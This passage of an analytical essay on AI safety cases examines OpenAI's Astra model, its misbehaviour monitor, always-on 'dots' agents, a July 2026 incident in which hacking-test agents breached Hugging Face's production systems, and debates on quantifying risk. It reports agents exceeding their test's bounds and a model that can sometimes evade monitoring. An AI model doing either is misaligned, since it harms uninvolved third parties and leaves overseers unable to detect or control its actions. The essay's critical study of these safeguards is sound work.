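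OpenAI argues in its defence that Astra is less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but fewer flags could mean either less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to detect, at least if the flags depend on the model's written reasoning.

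The monitor matters mainly if Astra's training has failed. In that case, it may face a model that hides what it is doing, which is where the monitor performed worst. An assessor should therefore decide how much to rely on the monitor based on the adversarial tests, not on how well it detects ordinary mistakes. OpenAI gives the assessor good reasons to rely on it less, but no figure for the harm that could follow if both the training and the monitor failed.

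OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The phrase comes from its *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company judges how likely severe harm is with safeguards taken into account. So OpenAI describes Astra's abilities without safeguards and its judgement of the risk with them, but readers can't tell how much the safeguards are supposed to reduce the risk.

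Astra's conditions of use have also changed since its release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, its main safety document for the model. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. OpenAI had observed in July that a model that works for a long time has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A safety case for Astra as a chatbot or coding assistant would therefore need review before anyone applied it to dots.

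### The July evaluation

A safeguard that works well in a product can be missing from the laboratory where the developer tests the same kind of model. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets, but according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), they breached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

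Anyone who judged the test safe had to assume that it was isolated from the outside world, and it was not. After further testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident, which implies that they were not protecting the test. A safety document that listed those safeguards as "in place" would have been accurate for OpenAI's customers, but it would have wrongly implied that Hugging Face was protected from the test.

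This is a particular problem for AI because developers have good reasons to remove safeguards during tests. If a model refuses every harmful request, a test may not show how dangerous it would be without its refusals, which the Institute's example depends on knowing. But a test without safeguards creates the risk it is supposed to measure. The isolation of the test environment has to replace the missing safeguards, so the developer should check it before each test and consider what the model could reach if the isolation failed. The other company had no part in the decision to run the test and should not have to depend on an unchecked assumption.

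OpenAI responded by tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence that its safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new requirements.

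### If nobody can calculate the risk

Many people doubt that anyone can meaningfully quantify these risks. There is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a failure rate, and attackers change their methods in response to safeguards. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. They also note that if the worst outcome is human extinction, its severity appears infinite, so even a negligible probability would dominate the calculation. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

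Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that developers should publish numerical estimates of risk before and after safeguards, including an allowance for dangers that nobody has thought of. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, all from March 2025 or earlier, and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. They would welcome outside disputes over these estimates, because the company would have had to reveal its reasoning. They suspect that companies avoid such estimates because honest ones would look unacceptable.

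They are right that "acceptable" can conceal almost any level of risk, but a number can also mislead. If a developer guesses that its filter will reduce a risk from 1% to 0.01%, readers may mistake the second figure for a measurement and forget that the filter is unfinished. Reporting both figures, as Collman and colleagues request, helps if the developer also says which safeguards each figure assumes.

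A developer that cannot defend any probability estimate can still describe the status of its safeguards and the consequences of losing them. For Astra, it could write: "Without safeguards, the model can break into many well-protected systems with little human help. Monitoring is in place, but the model can sometimes evade it when instructed to, and we can change the monitoring without anyone's consent." Each part of that statement is something OpenAI has reported or an outsider could check.

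A qualitative argument is often enough to reject a safety case. If a model could help a novice cause mass deaths and the only filter is still a plan, the developer should wait whether the risk is 1% or 5%. Qualitative arguments are less helpful once the filter is working and the dispute is over whether it works well enough, because settling that requires comparing the remaining risk with a limit. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to move from broad descriptions towards measured risks as methods improve. Until then, a developer can report a range for the risk, explain which inputs are guesses, and show which of those guesses would change the decision.
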